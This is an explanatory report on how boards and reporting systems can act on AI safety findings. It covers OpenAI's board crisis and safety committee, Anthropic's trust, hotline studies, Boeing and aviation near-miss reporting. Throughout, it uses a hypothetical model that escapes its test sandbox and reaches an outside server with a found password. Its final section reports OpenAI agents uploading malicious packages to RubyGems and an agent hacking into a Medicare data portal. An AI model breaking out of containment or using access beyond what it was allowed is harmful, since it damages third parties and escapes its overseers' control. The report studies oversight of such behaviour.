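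The directors could dismiss an executive, but they couldn't make engineers keep working. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay on, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

#### What later evidence adds

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. They had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that they had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. The directors who replaced them published this summary, which is a reason for some caution, but former directors later gave the court a similar explanation.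 Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes them as citing Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

So the board probably acted because it believed it couldn't rely on the person who told it about test results, not because of a dangerous test result. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Such doubt is a serious problem for directors who depend on managers for nearly all their information, even if every product is safe.

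Sutskever's deposition makes the board look worse. He had relied on Murati for much of the memo and hadn't checked her accounts with the other people they named, because it "didn't occur" to him. He knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing those people. He called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and said he now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about it either way.

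Murati testified that Altman had deceived her and others at times, but that she still wanted him to stay because "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to a trial report that SarkariForms reposted, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, told the jury that she signed the staff letter only because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If other employees reasoned the same way, the letter shows that they wanted the company to survive, but it is weak evidence of whether they thought Altman had been honest.

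The trial didn't settle that question, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). When asked on the stand whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman said he believed so.

Staff and investors will not necessarily defeat a board that puts safety first. OpenAI's directors chose the most disruptive step available to them, dismissing the chief executive, and gave the public almost no evidence for it. A three-week delay while engineers repair a sandbox would be much less likely to make anyone resign. A board needs a way to intervene without dismissing the chief executive, and OpenAI has since created one.

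### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board created this committee in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it, so he was helping to oversee the safety of his own launches. The committee could only make recommendations. He left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

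The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object. After talking to them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and agreed to conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

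The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the board of the for-profit company. It can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If the engineer worked at OpenAI and her memo reached this committee, its members could hold back the model without asking anyone who answers to investors.

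The for-profit company's charter also requires its directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which removes the most obvious reason for ignoring the engineer's memo. But a director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from early access to new models can still vote to release one.

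#### What the committee hears

Under the memorandum, Kolter receives all the safety information that the for-profit company's directors receive, and he can attend their meetings. If those directors get only the line about a "sandbox misconfiguration", he will get only that line too. The nonprofit can also ask for reasonable access to the company's models and employees, and its board decides what is reasonable if the two organisations disagree. The committee could therefore ask to talk to the engineer, but it would need a reason to seek her out. Neither attorney general's conditions require staff to report particular findings to the committee.

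The conditions also do not require it to respond to a finding. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 would be a good counterexample if the committee ordered it, but it is unclear who made it.

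When the new structure began, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. The same director might therefore approve a revenue plan that depends on a launch and also decide whether the launch is safe. The memorandum's remedies are yearly training on directors' duties and a requirement that, within a year, at least one more director serve only the nonprofit. The second will probably help more, because training can't do much about a director's wish to see the plan succeed.

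### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and elect four of the company's seven directors. The Trust can't stop a release itself, so it affects safety decisions only through the directors it elects.

At an ordinary company, directors who delay a lucrative model can lose their seats at the next election. Under Delaware law, a director elected by a particular class of shares can generally be removed without cause only by that class. The four directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees would have enough votes to hold back a model, and generally only the trustees could remove them without cause for doing so. But the trustees don't receive the engineer's memo, so they may not find out if those directors read it and do nothing.

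Investors can override the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. Anthropic calls this a failsafe. Fried and Reiter, who call it a "kill switch", wrote in May 2026 that its full details were not public.

Anthropic's listing may have changed who can use the override. If the override has survived in its earlier form and counts all the votes, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without the co-founders, who hold a narrow majority. Trustees who wanted to resist pressure for a launch would then need to worry less about outside investors than about the people who run the company, whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

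### Should anyone be able to overrule investors?

Fried and Reiter call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors, aren't answerable to investors, and can put a mission ahead of profit. The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. Nobody can remove them, and their pay can't be tied to results because a goal such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and also set back their own cause.

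The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's "social mission". In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board wanted.

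Fried and Reiter read OpenAI's crisis the same way. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to found competing companies. They conclude that regulators shouldn't count on AI companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, at least without a way for investors to remove them.

The paper's warning is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two companies have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and Ben & Jerry's kept its disputes private for about twenty years before the arrangement collapsed. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, as the paper discloses.

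OpenAI fits the argument less well than Ben & Jerry's. If WilmerHale was right that the directors didn't act over product safety, the episode is weak evidence about what happens when guardians act on a safety warning. Fried and Reiter allow for this, but say the harm followed whatever the motive. But the claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission depends on knowing what they were trying to achieve. If they wanted a chief executive who told the board more, they failed to replace the one they had, though the new board set up an anonymous hotline and, a few months later, the safety committee. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

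#### The case for insulated directors

Investors receive most of the profit from an early release, while strangers may suffer much of the harm if the model is dangerous. Directors whom investors elect and can remove will therefore worry more about the money lost to a delay than about that harm. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, and they are probably right. But ordinary directors might avoid a crisis by letting the chief executive do as he likes, and the same habit would lead them to approve the engineer's model without scrutiny.

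Fried and Reiter accept that guardians inside AI companies could benefit society, since governments have limited ability to regulate such fast-moving technology. But they object that if one company gives up an opportunity for the sake of its mission, rivals without guardians will take it. That is a good argument against abandoning a whole line of research, but a weaker one against a short delay to repair a fault, because the company still gets to sell the model.

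They also doubt that OpenAI's present guardians will do too much in the near future. Rivals have caught up, engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and the nonprofit gains from the company's profits. These are reasons to expect the board to do too little, which is the older criticism. Toner and McCauley seem to agree that a company's own board isn't enough, since they argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI firms must not govern themselves.

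On balance, there is a stronger case for letting insulated directors decide on individual releases than for letting them control the whole company. A committee that can hold back a model, but can't dismiss the chief executive or merge the business, has fewer ways to cause a disaster. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI startup's board. Companies then couldn't abolish the committee when it became inconvenient, but its members would still need a reason to act.

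### Ways to force an answer

#### A threshold that stops the release

A company can decide in advance that a certain test result will block a launch. For instance, a rule might bar the release of any model that leaves its sandbox in more than 1% of test runs. The directors then make the decision while nobody is waiting for a product, and they don't need the courage to stop one nine days before its release.

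The engineer's model seems to fail because it escaped in one of fifty runs, or 2%, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 11%. If she ran the test 500 times and saw ten escapes, the range would narrow to roughly 1% to 4%. A manager who wanted to ship could dispute the statistics until launch day, or say that a run with a misconfigured sandbox shouldn't count.

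The company can also change the rule. Anthropic used to pause work on a model it could classify as dangerous, but said in February 2026 that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. A threshold in the company's charter would be harder to change, because shareholders would have to vote on any change, but this would also make it harder to correct if it turned out to measure the wrong thing.

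OpenAI's committee can halt a model that passes the thresholds. This is a sensible way to combine rules with judgment, because a model that passes every test may still worry the people who ran them. Letting directors approve a model that fails would be more dangerous, because the threshold would give them a reason to hesitate but wouldn't block the model.

#### Written reasons

Directors could be free to reject a safety report but required to record why. The US secretary of transportation has a similar duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal. The conditions set by the two attorneys general don't require OpenAI's committee to explain why it let a release go ahead.

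For the sandbox finding, the rule could require the model to stay unreleased until the directors have signed a page stating what they read, whom they questioned and why they accept the risk. Having to sign it would give each director a good reason to read the log first. The directors also couldn't let the release date pass without making a decision. Because the page would be a formal board record, a shareholder could probably inspect it later.

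Lawyers might write the same careful paragraph every time. Requiring the page to include the original finding and a point-by-point answer would make this harder. Asking the engineer whether the page describes her result correctly would also help. It would take her a few minutes and could expose a softened summary before the release.

#### Automatic notice to an outside body

The third device is to tell someone outside the company when the board has received a serious finding, or has decided to release a model despite one. The federal rule for auditors already requires this for some illegal acts. A similar rule for AI would work best if the notice went out automatically, because a company that judges which findings are serious enough to report has an incentive to understate their seriousness.

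OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before its nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the business or a move out of the state. It must also give him advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. So he should hear if OpenAI plans to weaken the committee, but he may not hear if the committee reads a warning and ignores it. His office could ask about safety decisions at its quarterly meetings with OpenAI's senior managers, but it would have to know what to ask.

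If companies had to notify a regulator of every anomaly, the regulator would receive far more reports than it could read, and managers would have another reason to keep findings out of writing. The regulator would also hold details that could help someone attack the company. A short list of events that require notice would reduce all of these problems. The list could reasonably include a model reaching an outside server with a password it found.

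Requiring the directors to give written reasons is probably the best of these measures to adopt first, because they keep their discretion and the company doesn't have to predict every dangerous result. The requirement would work better if the directors knew that their signed reasons and the engineer's original memo would go to an outside body on the day of the release. They would then have to write reasons that would still be convincing to someone who had read the memo.

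## How well have internal reporting systems worked in other industries?

Listed American companies have had to offer staff a confidential channel for accounting complaints since the early 2000s, and airlines, banks and shipping companies have their own systems. Staff use these channels heavily, and companies respond to most reports. There is less evidence that the channels prevent serious harm, and even less about reports that reach directors. *Board Compliance* (2018), a paper on directors' role in legal compliance, notes that there is very little empirical research on the subject.

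### Two million hotline reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, the largest seller of reporting systems. The data included each report's complaint type, how often managers opened it and how the company's review ended, but not what the employee had written.

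More than half of the reports (54.9%) concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and conflicts of interest, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress required the channels. A hotline at an AI company would probably receive mostly personnel complaints too, so whoever sorts the reports would have to recognise that the engineer's memo about the sandbox describes a different kind of problem.

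Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer significant lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Stubben and Welch summarise an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They found that companies whose use of their reporting system was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4% less. A company that would otherwise have had fifty pending lawsuits would have about forty-eight after the first year. This is a modest benefit, but a hotline also costs little.

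### More problems or more trust

A director who sees the number of reports double could reasonably be alarmed or pleased, because the company may have more problems or its staff may be reporting more of them. Suppose one AI developer has a hundred safety problems in a year and its staff report one in ten, while another has forty and its staff report half. The first board receives ten reports and the second receives twenty, although the second company has fewer problems and its board hears about a much larger share of them. A third company with two hundred problems, whose staff report one in ten, would also produce twenty reports.

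Stubben and Welch think that a high number of internal reports usually indicates that employees trust the reporting system. They found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, and argue that these companies should have had more if serious misconduct were driving the reports. They did not find that more employees at these companies went to regulators.

This is fairly good evidence against treating every report as a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company might encourage staff to speak up and also avoid lawsuits for unrelated reasons. Companies with active systems were older and more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. The researchers adjusted for such differences where they could measure them, but they couldn't measure everything that makes a company well run.

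Some executives still want no internal reports. An article republished by NAVEX about the research says many leadership teams had told compliance officers that their goal was zero reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists. In a 2014 survey that the article cites, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

Directors therefore need to compare the number of reports with a measure that managers don't control. They could survey staff anonymously about whether they would report a dangerous result, or have an internal auditor count the unreported serious findings in a sample of test logs. They should also ask what happened to the people reported for misconduct. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct mildly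 and hesitantly, which it calls the usual practice. As the title indicates, a reporting system may do harm in such a company.

### Testing the hotlines

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized listed US companies. He sent them four invented inquiries, about bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Each described possible misconduct and asked what to do. He published the study as *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018) and, in revised form, as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020).

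One company in five had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken web page or an email address that returned messages. One hotline described as anonymous accepted only emails sent from identifiable company accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and offer to take his report, which was meant to be anonymous. Thirteen per cent of companies openly discouraged anonymity, and companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

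Once a message got through, however, more than 90% of companies replied within two weeks. Soltes concludes that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore complaints. But a reply is only the first step, and he could not observe a full investigation. He cites the security company ADT, whose audit manager wrote that staff had called the hotline more than seven times over two years about the same theft. The company lost over $100,000, and the manager thought that properly investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

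The replies also varied in quality. In the bribery inquiry, a city council member who might later vote on the company's zoning wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more information, but forty-six gave a definite answer without it, with slightly more than half saying yes and the rest no. In the inquiry about delaying invoices, 18% of replies signed by a named person called the matter serious, compared with 4% of other replies. Soltes doesn't establish why, but people may well think harder about an answer they have to sign.

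The directors of an AI developer could copy this test with little effort. They could ask an auditor to submit an invented finding about a model, then check how long it took to reach the safety committee and whether its content had changed along the way. This would test the whole reporting route, including the manager's summary, whereas Soltes could check only the first reply.

### Who exposes fraud

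Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news items on each case to find out who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, ahead of journalists and industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) and the SEC (7%). Because they looked for whoever started the chain of events that exposed each case, they credit the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive famous for warning her chief executive.

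The 17% comes from a sample that contains only frauds that became public and led to a shareholder lawsuit, usually one that ended in a substantial settlement. If an employee told the audit committee about false invoices and the company corrected its accounts in time, the case wouldn't appear. The study therefore shows who exposes a fraud after a company has failed to deal with it internally, not how often internal reporting succeeds.

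Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. Money seems to have persuaded some people to come forward anyway. A federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

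Dyck and colleagues also compared fraud cases before and after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and a new auditing standard in October 2002 had given auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The researchers found no evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley's new protection for employees had any effect. This offers some support for giving a particular person a duty to look for problems, instead of only protecting people who volunteer to report them. But auditors also had other reasons to be careful, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed.

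Reports to the government may improve a company's later conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) examined employee complaints held by US authorities and found that the companies involved misreported their finances less than similar companies did for at least two years afterwards. These companies knew that an outside authority had the complaint, so a purely internal report might not have the same effect.

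### Officers who report to the board

The closest evidence on reporting to directors comes from banks. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how North American banks were organised in 2006, before the crisis, with how they performed from July 2007 to December 2008. It had data on whom the chief risk officer reported to at about 85 of the larger banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher shareholder returns and returns on equity. Those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than others.

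Most of the other arrangements that the researchers tested made no clear difference. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and in some tests they did worse. This suggests that it matters whether a risk officer can reach the directors without going through the executive whose growth plans she may want to restrain. However, a bank's caution might explain both why it gave its risk officer access to the board and why it bought fewer bad mortgages. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to rule this out. They also measured only losses to shareholders, not harm to anyone else.

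A higher rank doesn't necessarily make a compliance officer more effective. In *To control or to compromise?*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) found that companies with more senior compliance chiefs were more likely to violate the US law against bribing foreign officials. They infer that promotion can draw the officer into helping with aggressive policies. But companies may also promote the compliance chief because they have a bribery problem, or a powerful officer may uncover bribes that a weaker one would miss. They also found that auditors charged companies with senior compliance chiefs more even when no violation had occurred, which fits the idea that the companies were riskier to begin with.

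There is little evidence on whether the data protection officer or the shipping industry's Designated Person Ashore prevents harm. In 2023 European data protection authorities questioned thousands of organisations and officers. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and took no instructions on how to do the job, but some lacked the resources or the reporting line to top management that the law requires. The survey asked about working conditions, so it can't show whether companies that give their officers better conditions misuse less personal data.

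In 2005, a group of experts convened by the International Maritime Organization reviewed shipping's safety management code. They found benefits at companies that had embraced the code, but could not firmly connect it to accident figures because so many other things affect safety at sea. The effect of the designated person is even harder to isolate, because that role is only one part of the code. A designated person with direct access to senior management may still hear nothing if crew members on short contracts worry that they won't be rehired if they complain.

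### Boeing after the 737 MAX

After the second 737 MAX crash in 2019, Boeing's board created a committee on aerospace safety. The company also set up a central safety organisation and an internal reporting channel called Speak Up. In a later settlement with shareholders, it agreed to appoint an ombudsman for employees who inspect and approve aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing pays these employees to make decisions that can delay its own deliveries.

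On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found four bolts missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel the previous September so that a supplier's staff could repair rivets. Nobody had made the required record of the removal. That record would have prompted an inspection when the panel was put back.

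#### The expert panel

In 2020, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024), the review was already under way when the door panel failed, so it was not just a response to the accident. The experts published their report seven weeks after the failure, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

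The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture, Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Employees who check Boeing's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to training and procedures had confused people. The Senate Commerce Committee highlighted the finding that staff did not thoroughly understand Boeing's safety management procedures. The panel acknowledged that Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who act for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to interfere, but managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

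Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* reports that quality problems that emerged during the review made the panel more worried that Boeing's safety messages weren't reaching its whole workforce. Boeing replied that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more to do. The FAA accepted every recommendation. Its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) says 44 of them were for Boeing alone.

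#### What the sequence can show

Boeing's inspectors were still afraid to report problems even though the company had an active safety committee. The committee's work helped the directors defeat the second shareholder suit, but after more than four years of reform, the panel still heard doubts from the employees the ombudsman was supposed to help. An AI developer that creates a safety committee shouldn't assume that its test engineers will trust it within a year.

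In the case of the missing bolts, reporting failed at the first step, producing the information. Nobody recorded that the bolts had been removed, so there was no report for a manager to soften or a committee to read. The directors did know more broadly that production steps were being incorrectly certified, and they could have demanded quicker results, but it isn't clear that this would have prevented one undocumented repair.

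The sequence can't show whether the committee made Boeing safer, because nobody knows how many defects it prevented or how the company would have performed without it. Boeing also lost experienced workers during the pandemic and relied on a supplier with serious quality problems, and a committee of directors has little direct control over either.

Boeing said that reports through Speak Up rose sharply in early 2024. The directors can't tell from the number alone whether staff trusted the system more, looked harder for faults because of the accident, or had more faults to find.

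### Near misses in aviation

Confidential reporting by pilots and other aviation workers probably has the best reputation of any reporting system. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for much the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the airline whose plane crashed.

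The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use the system. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove details that identify people and send out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. NASA has received more than two million reports.

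It is easy to see how reporting helps when, for example, several crews say they misread the same chart, NASA passes this on, and the publisher redraws the chart. The 1974 crash is also good evidence that sharing a near miss could have saved lives, because the United crew had learned what the other pilots needed to know.

It is much harder to credit the system with the large fall in airline accidents since then. The same crash led the FAA to require equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which prevents the same kind of accident. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved. The reports can't settle the question either, because they are voluntary. NASA warns that they don't show how often a problem occurs, and a rise in reports may just mean that more pilots want protection from penalties.

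Information about near misses doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners around the airport in just over three years. The FAA could have moved the helicopter route based on those records, but did so only after the accident.

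The arrangement is still a useful model for AI companies. A test engineer whose manager had called the matter closed might still report the sandbox escape to a body that can't punish her or her employer. Other developers could then check whether their own models behaved the same way. Such a report would have to supplement one to her directors, because a body like NASA can send out an alert but can't hold back the release.

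### Differences at AI companies

#### Few firms

Stubben and Welch needed more than a thousand companies to detect a difference of a few per cent in lawsuits. The United States has only about five frontier developers, too few to detect an effect of that size. Researchers will have to rely on case studies and internal records, and the companies decide who sees those records.

Confidentiality is also harder to maintain at AI companies. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but perhaps four people at a developer run sandbox tests on a particular model, so any memo detailed enough to be useful would identify its writer. Removing the company's name might not help much either, since rivals could often guess it from a description of the model. But five companies could agree on a common format for reporting near misses much more easily than a thousand could.

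#### Rare disasters

Disasters, unlike lawsuits and fines, are too rare for counting them to show much about whether internal reporting works. Suppose good reporting halved a developer's annual risk of causing a disaster, from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, five developers with good systems would cause half a disaster between them on average, and five with bad systems would cause one, so either group could easily have none.

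Near misses are a better measure, because models leave their sandboxes more often than they cause disasters. But aviation investigators can study decades of crashes to learn which small errors lead to large ones, and AI developers don't have that history. They might carefully count sandbox escapes but not think to record whatever poses the real danger.

#### Unsettled standards

A hotline can bring a finding to someone more senior, but it can't give that person a standard for judging it. A Boeing mechanic knows that the panel needs four bolts, and an accountant knows that an invoice belongs in the month when it arrived. No comparable agreement exists on how often a model may leave its sandbox in testing before it becomes unsafe to release. An engineer may not be sure that an escape in one run out of fifty is worth reporting, and the person who receives her report may disagree with her in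 good faith. Soltes's inquiry about the car park divided compliance officers almost evenly, even though their companies had written policies on dealing with officials.

#### Fast releases

Soltes treated a reply within two weeks as timely, which is reasonable for most complaints about harassment or accounting, but the engineer has nine days before the release. He also quotes figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, showing that frauds exposed by a tip had typically been running for 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors. At its usual pace, a frontier developer could release four major models in those 17 months. Companies can move faster when they choose to, as Boeing did with its incident reports to directors, but an AI developer that bought a standard hotline would get a system designed for slower problems.

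## How far can outsiders enforce internal reporting?

A regulator's inspectors could find out in an afternoon whether the engineer's company has a reporting channel by reading the policy, ringing the hotline and asking when the directors last received a report. They would find it much harder to learn whether anyone had looked for dangerous behaviour in the company's models. A test that nobody ran leaves no record, so an inspector can't notice that one is missing unless she knows which tests a careful developer would have run.

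Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether staff told the truth. The manager's line about a "sandbox misconfiguration" is accurate, but an inspector would have to read the log to see what it omits. A company that mainly wants to satisfy its regulator will therefore spend its money on the reporting channel, which the regulator can see.

### Why a company might choose not to look

Penalties for harm can make a company less willing to look for it. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, made this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, even if no manager knew. A company can prevent some of these crimes by monitoring its employees. But monitoring also creates records and witnesses that help the authorities discover the crimes that still happen. If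 this second effect is large enough, the company can reduce its expected penalties by monitoring less.

The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a developer that doesn't monitor its models has a 10% chance of causing a serious harm in a year, the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering that harm, and the penalty is $100 million. Its expected liability is 10% × 20% × $100 million, or $2 million. If it monitors, the chance of harm falls to 6%, but its logs and memos raise the chance of discovery to 60%. Its expected liability is then 6% × 60% × $100 million, or $3.6 million. Monitoring cuts the chance of harm by two-fifths but raises the company's expected liability by $1.6 million, not counting the cost of the monitoring itself.

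Arlen and Reinier Kraakman took this further in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), arguing that a company should be liable for the harm and face an additional penalty if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. Lawmakers can create this difference in penalties with a discount for companies that do all three or a surcharge for those that don't.

Suppose the company that monitors reports every case that would otherwise be detected and pays a reduced penalty. Its expected liability is 3.6% of that penalty, which is below $2 million only if the penalty is below about $56 million. If monitoring costs $500,000 a year, the penalty has to be below about $42 million to keep the total under $2 million.

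A discount that makes monitoring worthwhile may still not persuade a company to report what it finds. Suppose its managers have discovered a harm that carries a $100 million penalty, and they think the authorities have a 30% chance of finding it on their own. Staying silent then costs the company $30 million on average, so reporting saves money only if the reduced penalty is lower than that.

With a surcharge, the authorities keep the $100 million penalty for the harm and add a separate one for failing to monitor. If they check a company's monitoring only after they discover a harm, they will catch a company that doesn't monitor 2% of the time, so the extra penalty has to exceed $80 million to make up the $1.6 million difference. If they inspect one company in five every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, $8 million is enough. But the inspectors must recognise bad monitoring. If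 a safety team that runs only easy tests can pass nine inspections out of ten, the extra penalty has to go back up to $80 million.

| Arrangement | Chance of harm | Chance of discovery | Penalty ($ million) | Expected liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10% | 20% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Monitoring | 6% | 60% | 100 | 3.6 |
| Monitoring, with a discount for self-reporting | 6% | 60% | 55 | 2.0 |
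| No monitoring, with a surcharge after a discovered harm | 10% | 20% | 180 | 3.6 |

These figures are invented, and companies have other reasons to monitor. A developer whose models keep breaking into other companies' servers will lose customers, and its engineers need to know how a model behaves to improve it. The argument is most convincing for tests that have little commercial value and might produce an embarrassing record, and the sandbox test could easily be one of them.

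### RubyGems and Medicare

On 11 May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language. They also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, according to outside researchers quoted in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Standard. RubyGems had to stop accepting new accounts for a time, and later found no evidence that the attempted theft had succeeded.

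The researchers traced the attack to OpenAI four months later, partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names. They told Infosecurity Magazine that, as far as they could learn from people in the RubyGems community, OpenAI had never admitted responsibility to RubyGems (*OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved, but said they had used the site for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information.

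The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. A third possibility is that someone saw the activity and thought it harmless, an error of judgment that a better definition of an incident might prevent. An outsider who has only the company's statement can't tell which of these happened.

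The Medicare breach came to light only because OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the timeline, based on documents released by an Australian minister. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

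OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The agency was also slow to escalate the report. Its staff noticed OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it should tell people sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents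 by Australian inquiry*.

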